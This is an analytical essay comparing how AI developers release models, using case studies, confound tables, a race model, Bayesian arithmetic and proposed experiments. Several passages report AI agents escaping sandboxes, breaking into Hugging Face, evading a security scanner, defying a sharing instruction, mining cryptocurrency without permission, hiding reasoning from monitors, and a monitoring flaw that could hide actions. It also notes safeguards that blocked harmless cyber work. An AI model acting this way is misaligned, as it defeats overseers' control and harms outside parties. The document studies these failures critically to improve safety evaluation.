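By the autumn, the two companies' strategies were hard to describe as opposites. Anthropic had adopted OpenAI's combination of a safeguarded public version and a more permissive one for approved users. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) describes the two products as the same model with different levels of safeguards. OpenAI had meanwhile become more restrictive. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that when OpenAI prepared to release GPT-6 Astra in September, it at first limited the model's most powerful cyber abilities to trusted testers.

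Much of the difference between releases now lies in their safeguards, which a company can change without renaming the model or announcing a launch. In November Anthropic released another pair, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 60% fewer cyber requests than its predecessor in early testing. Anthropic says the safeguards are just as robust, which could be true if most of the earlier blocks had stopped harmless work. But a researcher who recorded both Fable 5.2 and its predecessor as "general release with safeguards" would miss a large change in what the public could do.

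OpenAI also began to slow down at stages before release. In August it paused part of its training for two weeks, and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* quotes its explanation that developing and testing models internally becomes riskier as they become more capable. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, OpenAI wrote that it was pacing both development and release. It gave GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model it had held back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. A model now has to pass one safety review before it moves from research to internal use and another before it reaches customers.

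This is a considerable change for the company most closely associated with iterative deployment, though not a reversal, since OpenAI had allowed for such exceptions in 2025 and still releases models in steps. The change is that OpenAI now accepts that a model can be too risky for its own staff to use freely. OpenAI was describing its own conduct four months after a serious failure, when it had good reason to look careful. Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of a change than the statement, because it delayed a product that OpenAI could have sold.

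Some employees at both companies think the change hasn't gone far enough. Mills (2026) reported on 24 November that more than two dozen sources saw a dangerous and growing gap between AI's power and people's ability to control it (*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, these sources said some internal models had hidden how they reached their answers or given misleading explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. Some employees believed the problems could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

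Most of the sources were anonymous, and worried people may be more willing than others to talk to a reporter. But there were enough sources that Mills is unlikely to have found only one or two discontented employees. The companies also conceded part of the concern. An OpenAI spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reported that Anthropic had delayed an early stage of training for one recent model to strengthen its security.

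Anthropic's reply is very close to Lifland's argument, but it can support two opposite policies. If a model is dangerous even inside the company, the developer could release it sooner so that outsiders can help find its faults, or delay training it in the first place. By November 2026 both companies were moving cautiously towards the second option for their strongest models, so researchers have no developer to study that took the first.

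## How much do company size, incentives and capability distort the comparison?

By late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had such similar release strategies that the sharpest contrasts all come from earlier cases. Those cases score poorly on the checklist's question about who decided, because the companies chose their own strategies. The main exception is the US government's order of June 2026, which delayed public access to Claude Fable 5 by less than three weeks. To learn from the other cases, researchers have to ask how the companies already differed, and whether those differences make early release look better or worse than it is.

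At least six differences are probably confounds, affecting both when a company releases and how the release turns out.

| Difference | Effect on the release decision | Effect on the record | Direction of the distortion | Nearest thing to a correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Size and reputation | Large companies wait because errors cost them more | Reporters watch them closely, but they can afford more testers | Mostly favours early release | Meta's early releases in 2022 |
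| Commercial incentives | Companies with more to gain from being first release sooner | They have less time to test | Mostly counts against early release | The order of June 2026, which was too short |
| Capability | Companies hold back the models they fear most | Stronger models do more damage when misused, but may make fewer ordinary mistakes | Favours early release on misuse, counts against it on mistakes | GPT-4 in Bing and ChatGPT; outside tests of Mythos and GPT-5.5 |
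| Product and audience | Companies release sooner where mistakes seem harmless | People grow attached to companions and rely on search results | Either way | GPT-4 in Bing and ChatGPT, in part |
| Number of users | Companies that expect a large audience wait | More use causes more failures and reveals more faults | Counts against early release on total harm, favours it on faults found | Failure rates, where companies publish them |
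| Disclosure | Companies that favour openness may release sooner | Failures of unreleased models mostly stay private | Counts against early release on harm, favours it on lessons learned | Research papers, outside tests and court records |

Nobody has measured the size of any of these distortions, so they would cancel out only by luck.

### Large companies that released early

Jeff Dean told Google's staff in December 2022 that the company had much more reputation to lose than a startup. If large companies wait for that reason, and reporters then focus on whatever goes wrong, early release will look good even if waiting did no harm. Large companies that release early, as Meta did twice in 2022, help to separate the effect of size from the effect of delay.

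On 5 August Meta put BlenderBot 3, a chatbot with 175 billion parameters, on a public website open to any adult in the United States. In *BlenderBot 3*, Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) advocated public deployment for reasons close to OpenAI's. They argued that conversations with paid testers don't scale well and may not reflect what ordinary users care about. They also published the model's code and weights, although researchers had to request the largest version.

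Twenty days after Meta released BlenderBot 3 to the American public, Google let small groups of Americans try three narrow demos of LaMDA. Both were large advertising companies with chatbots of roughly similar size, yet they made nearly opposite decisions in the same country in the same month. Size alone therefore doesn't explain Google's caution. The two cases are less alike in other respects. BlenderBot 3 had its own research website, while people would probably have judged LaMDA as a possible replacement for Google's search engine. It is also hard to say which chatbot was better because Google had released neither its model nor its data, as Shuster and colleagues pointed out.

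BlenderBot 3 embarrassed Meta within days of its release. Hearing (2022) reported in *Meta asked users to test its A.I. chatbot* that the chatbot had repeated antisemitic stereotypes and seemed unsure whether Joe Biden was president. Meta had warned that it could be rude or offensive (Fortune, 2022). In a note added to Meta AI's *BlenderBot 3* (2022), Joelle Pineau, who led Meta's fundamental AI research, called the offensive responses painful but argued that public demos were still important for building robust systems. She said Meta had already collected 70,000 conversations.

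Meta did learn from the demo, using its data to train a successor, BlenderBot 3x (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023, *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*). In Xu and colleagues' evaluation, the successor gave good responses 94.4% of the time, compared with 85.3% for the original. They classed about 60,000 of the roughly 228,000 conversations they analysed as adversarial, meaning that a safety filter had flagged more than 5% of the messages.

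That is more hostile conversations than Anthropic bought from crowdworkers for its 2022 red-teaming study. The two totals aren't fully comparable, because Anthropic's testers were deliberately trying to cause harm, while some of Meta's users may just have been rude. BlenderBot 3 is good evidence for the absolute claim that a developer learns something about safety by releasing. It is weaker evidence for the comparative claim, because nobody knows how good the successor would have been if Meta had spent the same ten months paying people to attack the chatbot.

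A different team at Meta released Galactica, a language model trained on data that included 48 million scientific papers, in November 2022. Meta promoted its ability to summarise research and write encyclopedia articles. Meta AI (2022) warned in the documentation that the model could make things up and cautioned against using it in products without safeguards. Users soon found that it wrote plausible nonsense, some of it offensive. VentureBeat recalled a year later that Meta took down the demo after three days. The Conversation reported that the code was still available to anyone, so Meta had mainly removed the easiest way to use Galactica.

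An embarrassing launch by a large company is poor evidence that the company waited too long. Google released Bard late, and an embarrassing mistake became public before the release, but Meta released BlenderBot 3 and Galactica early and was embarrassed within days both times. Three months of public conversations with BlenderBot 3 also didn't prepare Meta for the reaction to Galactica, although the two systems had different purposes and somewhat different faults.

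The reaction to Galactica also shows why public outcry is a poor measure of harm. ChatGPT came out two weeks later with the same tendency to make things up, and it became one of the fastest-growing products ever. Pineau told VentureBeat that Galactica made things up less than other models did, but that people had expected a finished product they could use to write their papers. She had an obvious reason to defend Meta's model, but her explanation is plausible. Outcry depends on how far a system falls short of expectations as well as how often it fails, so the two receptions don't show that ChatGPT was safer.

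### A race to be first

Companies that gain a lot from being first have a reason to release sooner and test less. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, a theoretical paper from 2024, makes this argument about the time developers allow for evaluating their models.

If a hurried launch goes badly, people blame early release, even though a better-prepared company might have released just as early without trouble. This biases the comparison against early release.

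Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, built a mathematical model of the race. Qi describes the paper as preliminary and incomplete, and it has not had peer review, but its assumptions are simple enough to check. Two identical companies start work at the same moment, and each chooses a release time t. The longer a company works, the better its product becomes, quickly at first and then more slowly. Better products do less harm. The company that releases first gets a larger share of the market, and money earned later is worth less than money earned now. Each company therefore tries to maximise

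profit = e^(−rt) × quality at release × market share

In Qi's main example, the discount rate r is 0.1, quality is 1 − e^(−t), and harm is (1 − quality)². The first company to release gets 70% of the market and the second gets 30%. The units of time are arbitrary.

A company without a rival would release at 2.40, when further improvement stops being worth the wait. The best time for society is slightly later, at 2.64, because a company acting alone ignores the harm its product does to others. With a rival, each company is tempted to release just before the other in order to get the larger share. This undercutting continues back to about 0.38, where leading with a poor product earns the same as following at 2.40 with a good one:

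0.7 × e^(−0.038) × 0.32 ≈ 0.3 × e^(−0.24) × 0.91 ≈ 0.215

A product released at 0.38 has reached only 32% of its possible quality and has a harm score of 0.47, compared with about 0.008 at 2.40. In this example, nearly all of the extra harm comes from the race rather than from companies ignoring the harm they do to others.

Qi concludes that both companies release at 0.38, but this doesn't follow from the stated payoffs. If they released together, each would get half the market, worth about 0.15. Either could earn 0.215 by letting the other release first and waiting until 2.40. The payoffs fit better with one company releasing early and the other following much later. That would help researchers, because two identical companies would end up with different release dates. But real developers aren't identical, and the first to release is likely to be the one that worries least or has the most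 to gain.

The model also can't test iterative deployment, because in its basic version only longer development reduces harm, and a company learns nothing about safety by releasing. Qi's result that premature release does harm therefore comes partly from his assumptions. An extension lets a company release to a small part of the market, learn something about the risk, and then decide whether to expand. Starting small is best in that version, especially when the possible harm is very uncertain, but competition shortens the cautious stage. This result favours releasing in steps, but it also depends on the assumption that a small release is informative.

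Qi's real-world evidence is thin. The paper claims that four leading models came out within six days in November 2025, and treats this as confirmation that rivals release together. But by its own dates, one began rolling out on 12 November and another came out on the 24th. Even a tighter cluster wouldn't prove a race, since companies might release together because they bought similar chips at similar times.

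### Capability, audience and number of users

Anthropic held back Mythos Preview because it considered the model unusually dangerous. If companies do this regularly, the models they release late will be the ones that can do the most damage, and early release will look safer than it is because it involves weaker models. For factual errors, the bias can favor late release instead. Larger versions of LaMDA supported their claims better than smaller ones, so a company that waits for a stronger model may release one that makes fewer factual errors for reasons unrelated to testing.

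Matching two models on test scores may not remove this distortion. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) uses a formal model to compare releasing a system to everyone with giving it to defenders first, for five AI models from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview. When attackers and defenders always have the same model, the calculated frequency of attacks rises from 0.27 to 0.34 across the series, but defenders end up about as well off as before. The benefit of a head start depends mainly on the gap between the new model and the one attackers already have, and much less on the new model's absolute capability.

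These results come from a calibrated game, not observations of real attacks, but they suggest that researchers should also match models on how far each one exceeded what attackers could already use. GPT-5.5 and Mythos match fairly well on this measure because they appeared in the same month, when attackers had much the same alternatives, though Mythos's apparent lead makes the match imperfect.

The size of each increase in capability also affects how much anyone learns. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* points out that if competition produces a few large jumps in capability, developers will know less about how danger grows with capability. A company that releases ten small improvements has more chances to notice a trend than one that releases a single large improvement, even though both might count as early releasers.

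Differences between products are harder to correct for. Character.AI's founders launched quickly partly because they thought made-up answers were harmless in entertainment, and their companion chatbots then attracted teenagers. The choice of product influenced both the launch date and the kind of harm that followed. GPT-4 behaved differently in Bing and ChatGPT, which suggests that the product around a model can matter more than a few weeks of extra testing.

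The number of users confounds the comparison only before launch. Google was considering a chatbot for a voice assistant that hundreds of millions of people used, while OpenAI expected a small audience for ChatGPT, and those expectations could reasonably have influenced how cautious each company was. After launch, the size of the audience is partly a result of the release decision, so adjusting for it can hide some of the decision's effect. Someone deciding whether to release therefore needs to know the total number of failures as well as the failure rate, and the benefits to the additional users.

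### What companies disclose

Meta published users' conversations with BlenderBot 3, which makes it possible to estimate how many failures users did not report. Crowdworkers judged about 1.1% of the chatbot's messages inappropriate. At that rate, about 30,000 of the roughly 2.76 million messages in the data would be inappropriate. Users flagged only about 2,300 messages as inappropriate, and the crowdworkers considered 46% of those good. The flags therefore identified at most about 1,200 of the 30,000, or 4%.

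A company that relied on user flags would have reported a failure rate of about 0.1% for BlenderBot 3, and one that paid people to read a sample would have reported 1.1%. If two companies published those figures for different chatbots, the gap could come entirely from how they counted failures, but it would look like strong evidence about their release strategies.

Unequal disclosure usually makes early release look more harmful, because outsiders can publish a public chatbot's failures but rarely hear about those of an unreleased one. It can also make developers seem to learn more from early release. OpenAI has described in detail what it learned from ChatGPT's users, while Google has published much less about what thousands of employees found when they tested LaMDA. The papers on LaMDA's safety tests and on the people Anthropic hired to attack its assistants partly correct for this, because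 both companies reported faults in assistants that the public couldn't use.

### Rivals that hurry and rivals that learn

Spillovers between developers bias the comparison in both directions. ChatGPT's launch made Google hurry, which makes early release look better than it is. OpenAI could learn from GPT-4's misbehaviour in Bing, which has the opposite effect. Meta shared its BlenderBot conversations with the research community, so even a developer that had never released a chatbot could study how the public treats one.

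Spillovers also occur between one company's releases. When Meta announced Llama, its next major language model after Galactica, in February 2023, researchers had to fill in a form to get access. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, said this was because people had thrown "vitriol" at the company over Galactica, according to VentureBeat. Someone leaked Llama's weights a week later despite the restriction.

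The reaction to Galactica therefore influenced how Meta released Llama, so the two releases aren't separate tests of Meta's approach. If companies generally become more cautious after a bad launch, a comparison of cautious and bold companies will partly reflect luck. A bold company might have the better record only because nothing has gone wrong yet.

Researchers can partly correct the comparison by looking only at what happened before 30 November 2022, when ChatGPT was released and could begin to hurry other developers. BlenderBot 3, AI Test Kitchen, Character.AI's launch, Galactica and Anthropic's red-teaming study all came earlier. This cutoff avoids the largest spillover in the record, but it leaves less than four months of public use for BlenderBot 3 and even less for Character.AI, which is too short to reveal harms that build up slowly.

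### Scores and incident counts across companies

Researchers could look for a pattern across the whole industry instead of comparing a few cases. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using the judgments of seven outside experts. On a scale where an A is worth 4, Anthropic scored 2.66, OpenAI 2.28, Google DeepMind 2.01, Meta 1.32 and xAI 0.65.

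None of the indicators measures how soon or how widely a company releases its models, so Anthropic's first place is not evidence for cautious release, even though the company has held back more than one model. Several indicators concern policies, such as protection for whistleblowers, and one records whether the company answered the institute's own survey, as five of the nine did. A company can therefore improve its grade by disclosing more, without preventing any harm. The institute acknowledges that companies control what they disclose, which makes it hard to tell poor safety practice from poor transparency.

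The index's section on current harms comes closer to measuring outcomes. It mostly covers test scores and safeguards, but the 2026 edition added an indicator for major incidents. Anthropic and Alibaba added to their own records by disclosing incidents. Anthropic reported that hackers had used Claude against about thirty targets, and Alibaba's researchers described how one of their agents had mined cryptocurrency without permission. Most of OpenAI's incidents, by contrast, come from lawsuits and criminal investigations.

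Google's record includes the deaths that families blame on Character.AI, because the families also sued Google. Including them may be reasonable when judging Google's overall responsibility, since the plaintiffs alleged that it had contributed money and technology. But a comparison of release strategies should attribute the alleged harm to Character.AI's decision to release its chatbot, because Google had refused to launch an earlier one built by the researchers who went on to found Character.AI.

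The institute stopped collecting evidence for the index on 3 June 2026, a month before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so the scores leave out one of the most serious known failures of a model inside a company. The institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally, and that some now make restraint depend on what competitors do. Such conditions make the companies' release decisions even less independent of one another.

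OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, which avoids some of these problems. When two models are given the same questions, differences in audience and press coverage no longer matter, and neither company is the only judge of its own work. But many things besides release strategy affect a model's score. If one company's model gives harmful answers to 4% of the prompts and the other's to 8%, the first company might have learned more from its users, tested for longer before launch, or spent more on safety training. Both companies had also been offering chatbots to the public for about two years, so the tests didn't compare a company that releases its models with one that withholds them.

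Incident databases cover more companies, but they depend heavily on what people notice and report. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, includes a press article about Galactica that accuses Meta of hubris. Such articles are useful records of what went wrong, but reporters cover some companies more than others. If a famous company and an obscure one each have 100 serious failures, and reporters find 20 at the famous company but two at the obscure one, the database will show ten times as many incidents for the famous company.

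Researchers could combine these sources, for example by checking whether companies with better test scores have fewer incidents per user. This would be useful, but they would still learn little about release strategy, because with nine companies and at least six important differences between them, many explanations would fit the same pattern.

### How far should the evidence change anyone's mind?

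A hypothetical example shows how much these distortions weaken the evidence for the claim that early release works better than longer testing or restricted access. Suppose one developer released early and fixed faults its users found, while another released late and had a bad launch. The probability of seeing this record might be 0.9 if the claim is true.

It might also have a probability of 0.7 if the claim is false. Users will report faults to any company that releases a chatbot, and a large company in a hurry may have a bad launch however well it used the delay. The likelihood ratio measures how much more probable the record is if the claim is true than if it is false:

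0.9 / 0.7 ≈ 1.29

Someone who was 50% confident in the claim started with odds of 1 to 1. Multiplying by the likelihood ratio gives odds of 1.29 to 1, or a confidence of 1.29 / 2.29, which is about 56%. Three independent cases of the same strength would multiply the odds by 1.29 three times, giving about 2.13 to 1, or 68%.

The result depends heavily on the assumed probabilities. Each row of the table starts from 50% confidence.

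| Probability of the record if the claim is true | Probability if it is false | Likelihood ratio | Confidence after one case | Confidence after three independent cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 4.50 | 82% | 99% |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.80 | 64% | 85% |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.29 | 56% | 68% |
| 0.9 | 0.85 | 1.06 | 51% | 54% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.00 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.86 | 46% | 39% |

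In the first five rows, the record is what a supporter of early release would expect, with a probability of 0.9 if the claim is true. The rows differ only in the second probability, which is how likely other causes would be to produce the same record if the claim were false. Meta's bad launches are a reason to raise this second probability, because they suggest that a large company can have a bad launch whether it releases early or late. If it rose from 0.7 to 0.85, one case would increase confidence to 51% instead of 56%. A better-matched comparison would lower it by ruling out some of the other explanations. In the last row, the record is slightly more likely if the claim is false, as with a smooth launch after a long delay.

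The figures for three cases assume that the cases are independent of one another, whether the claim is true or false. The real cases are not independent, because ChatGPT's launch hurried Google and ended Anthropic's wait. Suppose that, given the first case, each of the other two has a probability of 0.95 if the claim is true and 0.9 if it is false. Each then multiplies the odds by only about 1.06, and the three cases together raise confidence from 50% to 59% instead of 68%. If the first case had made the other two certain, they would add nothing and confidence would stay at 56%.

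People also start from different levels of confidence. With the original probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7, one case would move a sceptic from 20% to 24% and a supporter from 80% to 84%, leaving them almost as far apart as before. Three independent cases would bring them only to 35% and 89%.

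## What can tests within one company add?

A test inside one company removes some of the differences that make comparisons between companies hard to interpret. A developer's size, reputation and attitude to risk stay much the same when it compares two versions of its safeguards or gives a new model to some users before others. The developer still needs something to compare, and comparing results before and after a change is the easiest option but gives the weakest evidence.

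### A pause during internal use

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a model built to work on its own for very long periods. During limited, monitored use by OpenAI's staff, the model misbehaved in ways that the company's tests had not captured. Earlier models usually gave up when they met a security restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way round it. Once, it got out of its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it, and posted its work on a public website despite an instruction to share it only inside the company. Another time, it evaded a security scanner while trying to obtain other systems' private answers to a problem.

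OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, and trained the model to remember its instructions for longer. It also added a monitor that reviews a whole sequence of actions, because steps that look harmless one at a time can add up to something a user would never approve. It then replayed a "small set" of the tasks in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards running. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access.

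The choice of tasks could have produced much of this improvement by itself. OpenAI chose tasks where the model had misbehaved before, and the old safeguards had presumably missed many of those failures. Suppose the old safeguards caught half of all such failures, more or less at random, and OpenAI replayed 20 that they had missed. Their original score on those 20 would be zero. If OpenAI ran the same safeguards again, they would catch about ten, which would look like a large improvement although nothing had changed.

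The two runs differed in other ways. OpenAI acknowledged that the model might not repeat the same action each time, because of randomness and because the company couldn't reconstruct the original conditions perfectly. It also gave no counts, so "considerably more" could mean nine actions out of ten instead of five, which could easily be luck, or 90 out of 100 instead of 50, which could not.

OpenAI also judged how severe the failures were. It classed as minor a command that would have stopped every process the model was allowed to stop on its machine if the command had not timed out first. The failure was harmless if judged by its result, but someone who grades failures by what could have happened might disagree.

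OpenAI could run a better test fairly cheaply. It can run the same model on the same task as often as it likes, whereas nobody can rerun a company's history. It could run each task many times with the old safeguards and many times with the new ones, then ask outsiders to grade the results without telling them which safeguards were in use. It should also include ordinary tasks to count false alarms, since OpenAI admitted that the first version of the new safeguards was deliberately conservative and that it was still reducing unnecessary interruptions.

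OpenAI added that it had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since it restored access. How reassuring this is depends on how much staff used the model. Even 1,000 sessions without a serious failure would be compatible with a true failure rate of about three in 1,000.

### Replaying the Hugging Face incident

In the same month, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, escaped a sandbox and broke into Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report, this happened during tests of hacking ability, and the company had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. Most of the activity came from a research model that only OpenAI used.

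The report also lists earlier signs of trouble. In May, agents began sending one another messages through an internal store of software packages, and in early July they compromised that store and caused an outage. Either staff understood at least one of these events at the time and the company failed to correct a known problem before it became much worse, or a failure surfaced inside the company and nobody recognised it. Both possibilities count against the idea that using a model is enough to make it safer.

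OpenAI later expanded its monitoring and replayed the recorded behaviour with the new monitors running. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that the new monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. OpenAI believes the alert would have given its staff time to intervene.

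A real incident in September partly tests that belief. During training, another model reached the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. Monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). If the response had taken as long in July, OpenAI would have stopped the agents about three hours after they escaped, more than a day before the breach. OpenAI's claim is therefore plausible, although the agents could have done other damage in those three hours.

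The replay is much weaker evidence about the next incident. OpenAI expanded the system after learning what had gone wrong, so catching that incident was close to the minimum to expect of it. Diario TI's *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face* adds that nobody has published an independent check of the reconstruction, and that OpenAI's monitors for misaligned behaviour were not running during the original tests. The recorded agents therefore had no such monitor to evade, but future agents might try to evade one.

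That danger is realistic. The AI safety nonprofits METR and Redwood Research each sent a researcher to examine OpenAI's monitoring between 21 July and 11 August. They found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI said it had fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the researchers had not verified this. They assessed the system as it stood on or before 21 July, so their findings don't show how well the expanded version works.

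### Is this evidence for public release?

OpenAI wrote in July that its experience with the long-running model had "reinforced the value of iterative deployment". That experience supports one part of the doctrine, since the model did things in practical use that existing tests had missed. But OpenAI found those failures, paused access and improved the safeguards without releasing the model to the public. For this kind of failure, the episode is evidence for monitored internal use over general release, because a developer that went straight to a public launch would have found the same problems but exposed many more people to them.

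Testing and use are also less distinct than OpenAI suggests. One of its two main examples, the escape onto a public website, happened during an internal evaluation. A longer, more realistic test might have found more such failures before staff relied on the model for their work.

The Hugging Face incident is even weaker evidence for public release, because the agents were taking part in a test and the main model was not public. Public release comes even later than outside tests of a finished model shortly before launch, and Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the incident because it arose much earlier in development.

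Internal use also has limits, because OpenAI's staff are mostly adults with technical jobs. Their use is unlikely to reveal how a lonely teenager will use a chatbot or how many people will want to write medical spam, but they are well placed to discover that an agent ignores restrictions during a long programming task. The most informative stage therefore depends on the kind of failure, and a study that counted all failures together would obscure this difference.

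Harm from internal use can also reach outsiders, as it did with Hugging Face. Even the minor escape had effects outside OpenAI. The model had publicly posted a harmless technique for training a small language model faster. OpenAI quickly withdrew the post, but other people had already copied the technique, and one of Anthropic's models used it in a later entry to the same contest.

### Giving some users early access at random

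None of these episodes had a control group. A developer could create one by recruiting a million volunteers and giving a randomly chosen half of them a new model first. Any large difference between the halves over the next few weeks would probably be an effect of the model.

Random assignment works well for effects that appear quickly in individual users. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) cites two experiments on the same coding assistant. Programmers with the assistant finished a task about 56% faster in a controlled experiment and completed about 26% more tasks in a field experiment at two companies. Developers could measure some safety outcomes in the same way, such as how often a model gives dangerous advice.

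Detecting rare harms requires very large groups. Suppose a new model raised the weekly share of users with possible signs of psychosis or mania by a fifth, from OpenAI's estimate of 0.07% to 0.084%. A trial would need about 616,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. A company with hundreds of millions of users could run such a trial, but a new developer could not.

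A trial also detects only what the developer chooses to measure, which is how OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update passed its test on users.

Slow harms are harder to detect because few companies would keep a control group on an old model for a year. Harms that spread through society are even harder to detect. If criminals with early access write more convincing scams, they can send them to people in both groups. Fraud might double in each group, and the trial would find no difference between them. Similarly, if a school changes its exams because some pupils have a new chatbot, the change affects all its pupils. These are the interference effects that Hudgens and Halloran described, and the adaptation prediction depends on them.

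Randomising users also compares a new model with an old one, but it doesn't show what the developer would have learned by holding the new one back. A company could test this by randomising its updates instead. For each routine update, it could toss a coin to decide whether to release it immediately or test it in house for another month. It could then compare the serious faults in the two groups, counting from the day each update was finished.

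Randomly choosing which updates to release at once and which to delay would be a true experiment on release, but a slow one. If 30% of the updates released at once had a serious fault and only 15% of the delayed ones did, the company would need about 118 updates in each group to detect the difference reliably. At 40 updates a year, that would take almost six years. The result would apply to routine updates, but might not apply to a model much more capable than any before it.

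### Staggered launches and Italy's ban

A company can capture some effects on society by launching in one country before another, because schools, courts and criminals in the first country then have time to react. The usual method for analysing such a launch is called difference-in-differences:

effect = (change in the country with the launch) − (change in the country without it)

If reported fraud rises by 8% in the country with the launch and by 5% in the other, the estimated effect is three percentage points. This method removes permanent differences between the countries, but it assumes that fraud would have changed equally in both without the launch. That assumption is doubtful if the company launched first in the country where it expected the least trouble.

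In a real example of the reverse, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns on 1 April 2023 and lifted the ban late that month. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues argue in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* that this was a good natural experiment because the regulator gave no warning and was enforcing privacy law rather than reacting to ChatGPT's economic effects. The ban also looks better for studying safety than the 2026 US order against Anthropic's models, because the Italian regulator was not responding to how much the model might help criminals.

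In *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) used the ban to study programmers. They collected public records from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, for more than 36,000 users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain. They checked whether each user recorded any productive activity on each day, and compared the four working days starting 27 March with the four starting 3 April.

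Overall, the ban had no clear effect on this measure. The estimated effect was a rise of 0.6 percentage points from a typical level of 23%, with a 95% confidence interval of −0.9 to +2.1 points. Less experienced users became slightly more active during the ban, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that beginners may struggle to spot ChatGPT's mistakes. The main sign that the ban harmed experienced users was that they resolved fewer reported problems.

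Other analyses of the same ban reached quite different conclusions.

| Study | Users | Comparison countries | Period | Main result of losing ChatGPT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 | Over 8,000 | Austria, France | Days around the start of the ban | Software releases fell by about 50% for two days among users who listed an employer or other organisation |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | Over 36,000 | Austria, France, Spain | Four working days on each side | No clear overall effect; less experienced users did more |
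| Bonabi and colleagues, 2025 | 88,022 | France, Portugal | Eight weeks before, four during, four after | Productivity fell by 6.4% |

The first row comes from Kreitmeir and Raschky's *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), which the 2024 paper replaced. Bonabi and colleagues also found that ChatGPT raised productivity most among inexperienced programmers, nearly the opposite of the 2024 result. They argue that a few days is too short a period because programmers design, write and test software in cycles. This is a reasonable objection, but a longer period also gives unrelated events more time to affect Italy and not its neighbours.

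Having many users doesn't solve that problem, because only one country had a ban. If something else slowed Italian programmers that month, studying ten times as many of them would only measure the slowdown more precisely. Kreitmeir and Raschky checked for this by pretending the ban had begun a week earlier, and by examining the week before Easter in 2022. Neither test produced a similar pattern, which makes an unrelated cause less likely.

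The ban was also easy to evade. Italians searched much more for software that disguises a user's location, and programmers could still use other AI tools, including the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. Any effect of ChatGPT may therefore be larger than the effect of the ban.

All three studies measured productivity, and Bertomeu and colleagues studied share prices, but none of them measured safety. Researchers could apply the same method to fraud reports or calls to crisis lines, but small changes in rare harms would be hard to detect in four weeks. If a country usually records 300 cases of a serious harm in that time, chance alone will often move the total by 30 in either direction, so an effect of 5%, or 15 cases, could not be distinguished from chance.

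Even an ideal safety study of the ban couldn't show what OpenAI would have missed without a public release, because the company kept learning from users in other countries throughout April 2023. Italians had also been using ChatGPT for four months before the ban, and taking away a familiar product may have different effects from never launching it.

### A protocol that a developer could follow

The Italian studies show how much a result can depend on choices that researchers make after an event, such as which outcome to count and for how long. A developer can rule out some of these choices by registering its predictions with an outside body before each release. The predictions need numbers so that they can turn out to be wrong, as in "fewer than one conversation in 10,000 will contain dangerous medical advice in the first three months." A warning that "the model may give harmful advice" would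 cover almost any later failure.

The developer should then log every serious failure by the stage at which it was found. OpenAI already divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. Testing by outside organisations should be a fourth stage, since OpenAI (2026) reported in August that two outside testing partners had found incidents in which its models went beyond the intended limits of a test. For each failure, the developer should also record the dates needed to calculate how long discovery and repair took, whether it had predicted the failure, and whether the failure returned in the next model.

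If companies defined severity the same way, their logs could be compared. Each failure needs two grades, one for the harm it did and one for the worst harm that could plausibly have followed. The command that timed out during OpenAI's replay would score low for actual harm and perhaps high for potential harm. Outside reviewers should assign the grades without knowing whether staff or the public found the failure.

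A log still can't show when staff would have found a fault that users reported first. A developer could estimate this by having one team of testers keep working on a frozen copy of the model after launch, without access to users' reports. Suppose that over three months users and the team find the same 24 serious faults, users find another 16, and the team finds another six. If the team found 22 of the 24 shared faults weeks after users had reported them, this would be good evidence that release reveals problems sooner.

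The same figures give a rough estimate of how many faults exist. The team found 24 of the users' 40 faults, or 60%. If the 30 faults it found in total are also 60% of all faults, then 50 exist and four remain undiscovered. The true number is probably higher, because some faults are hard for everyone to find.

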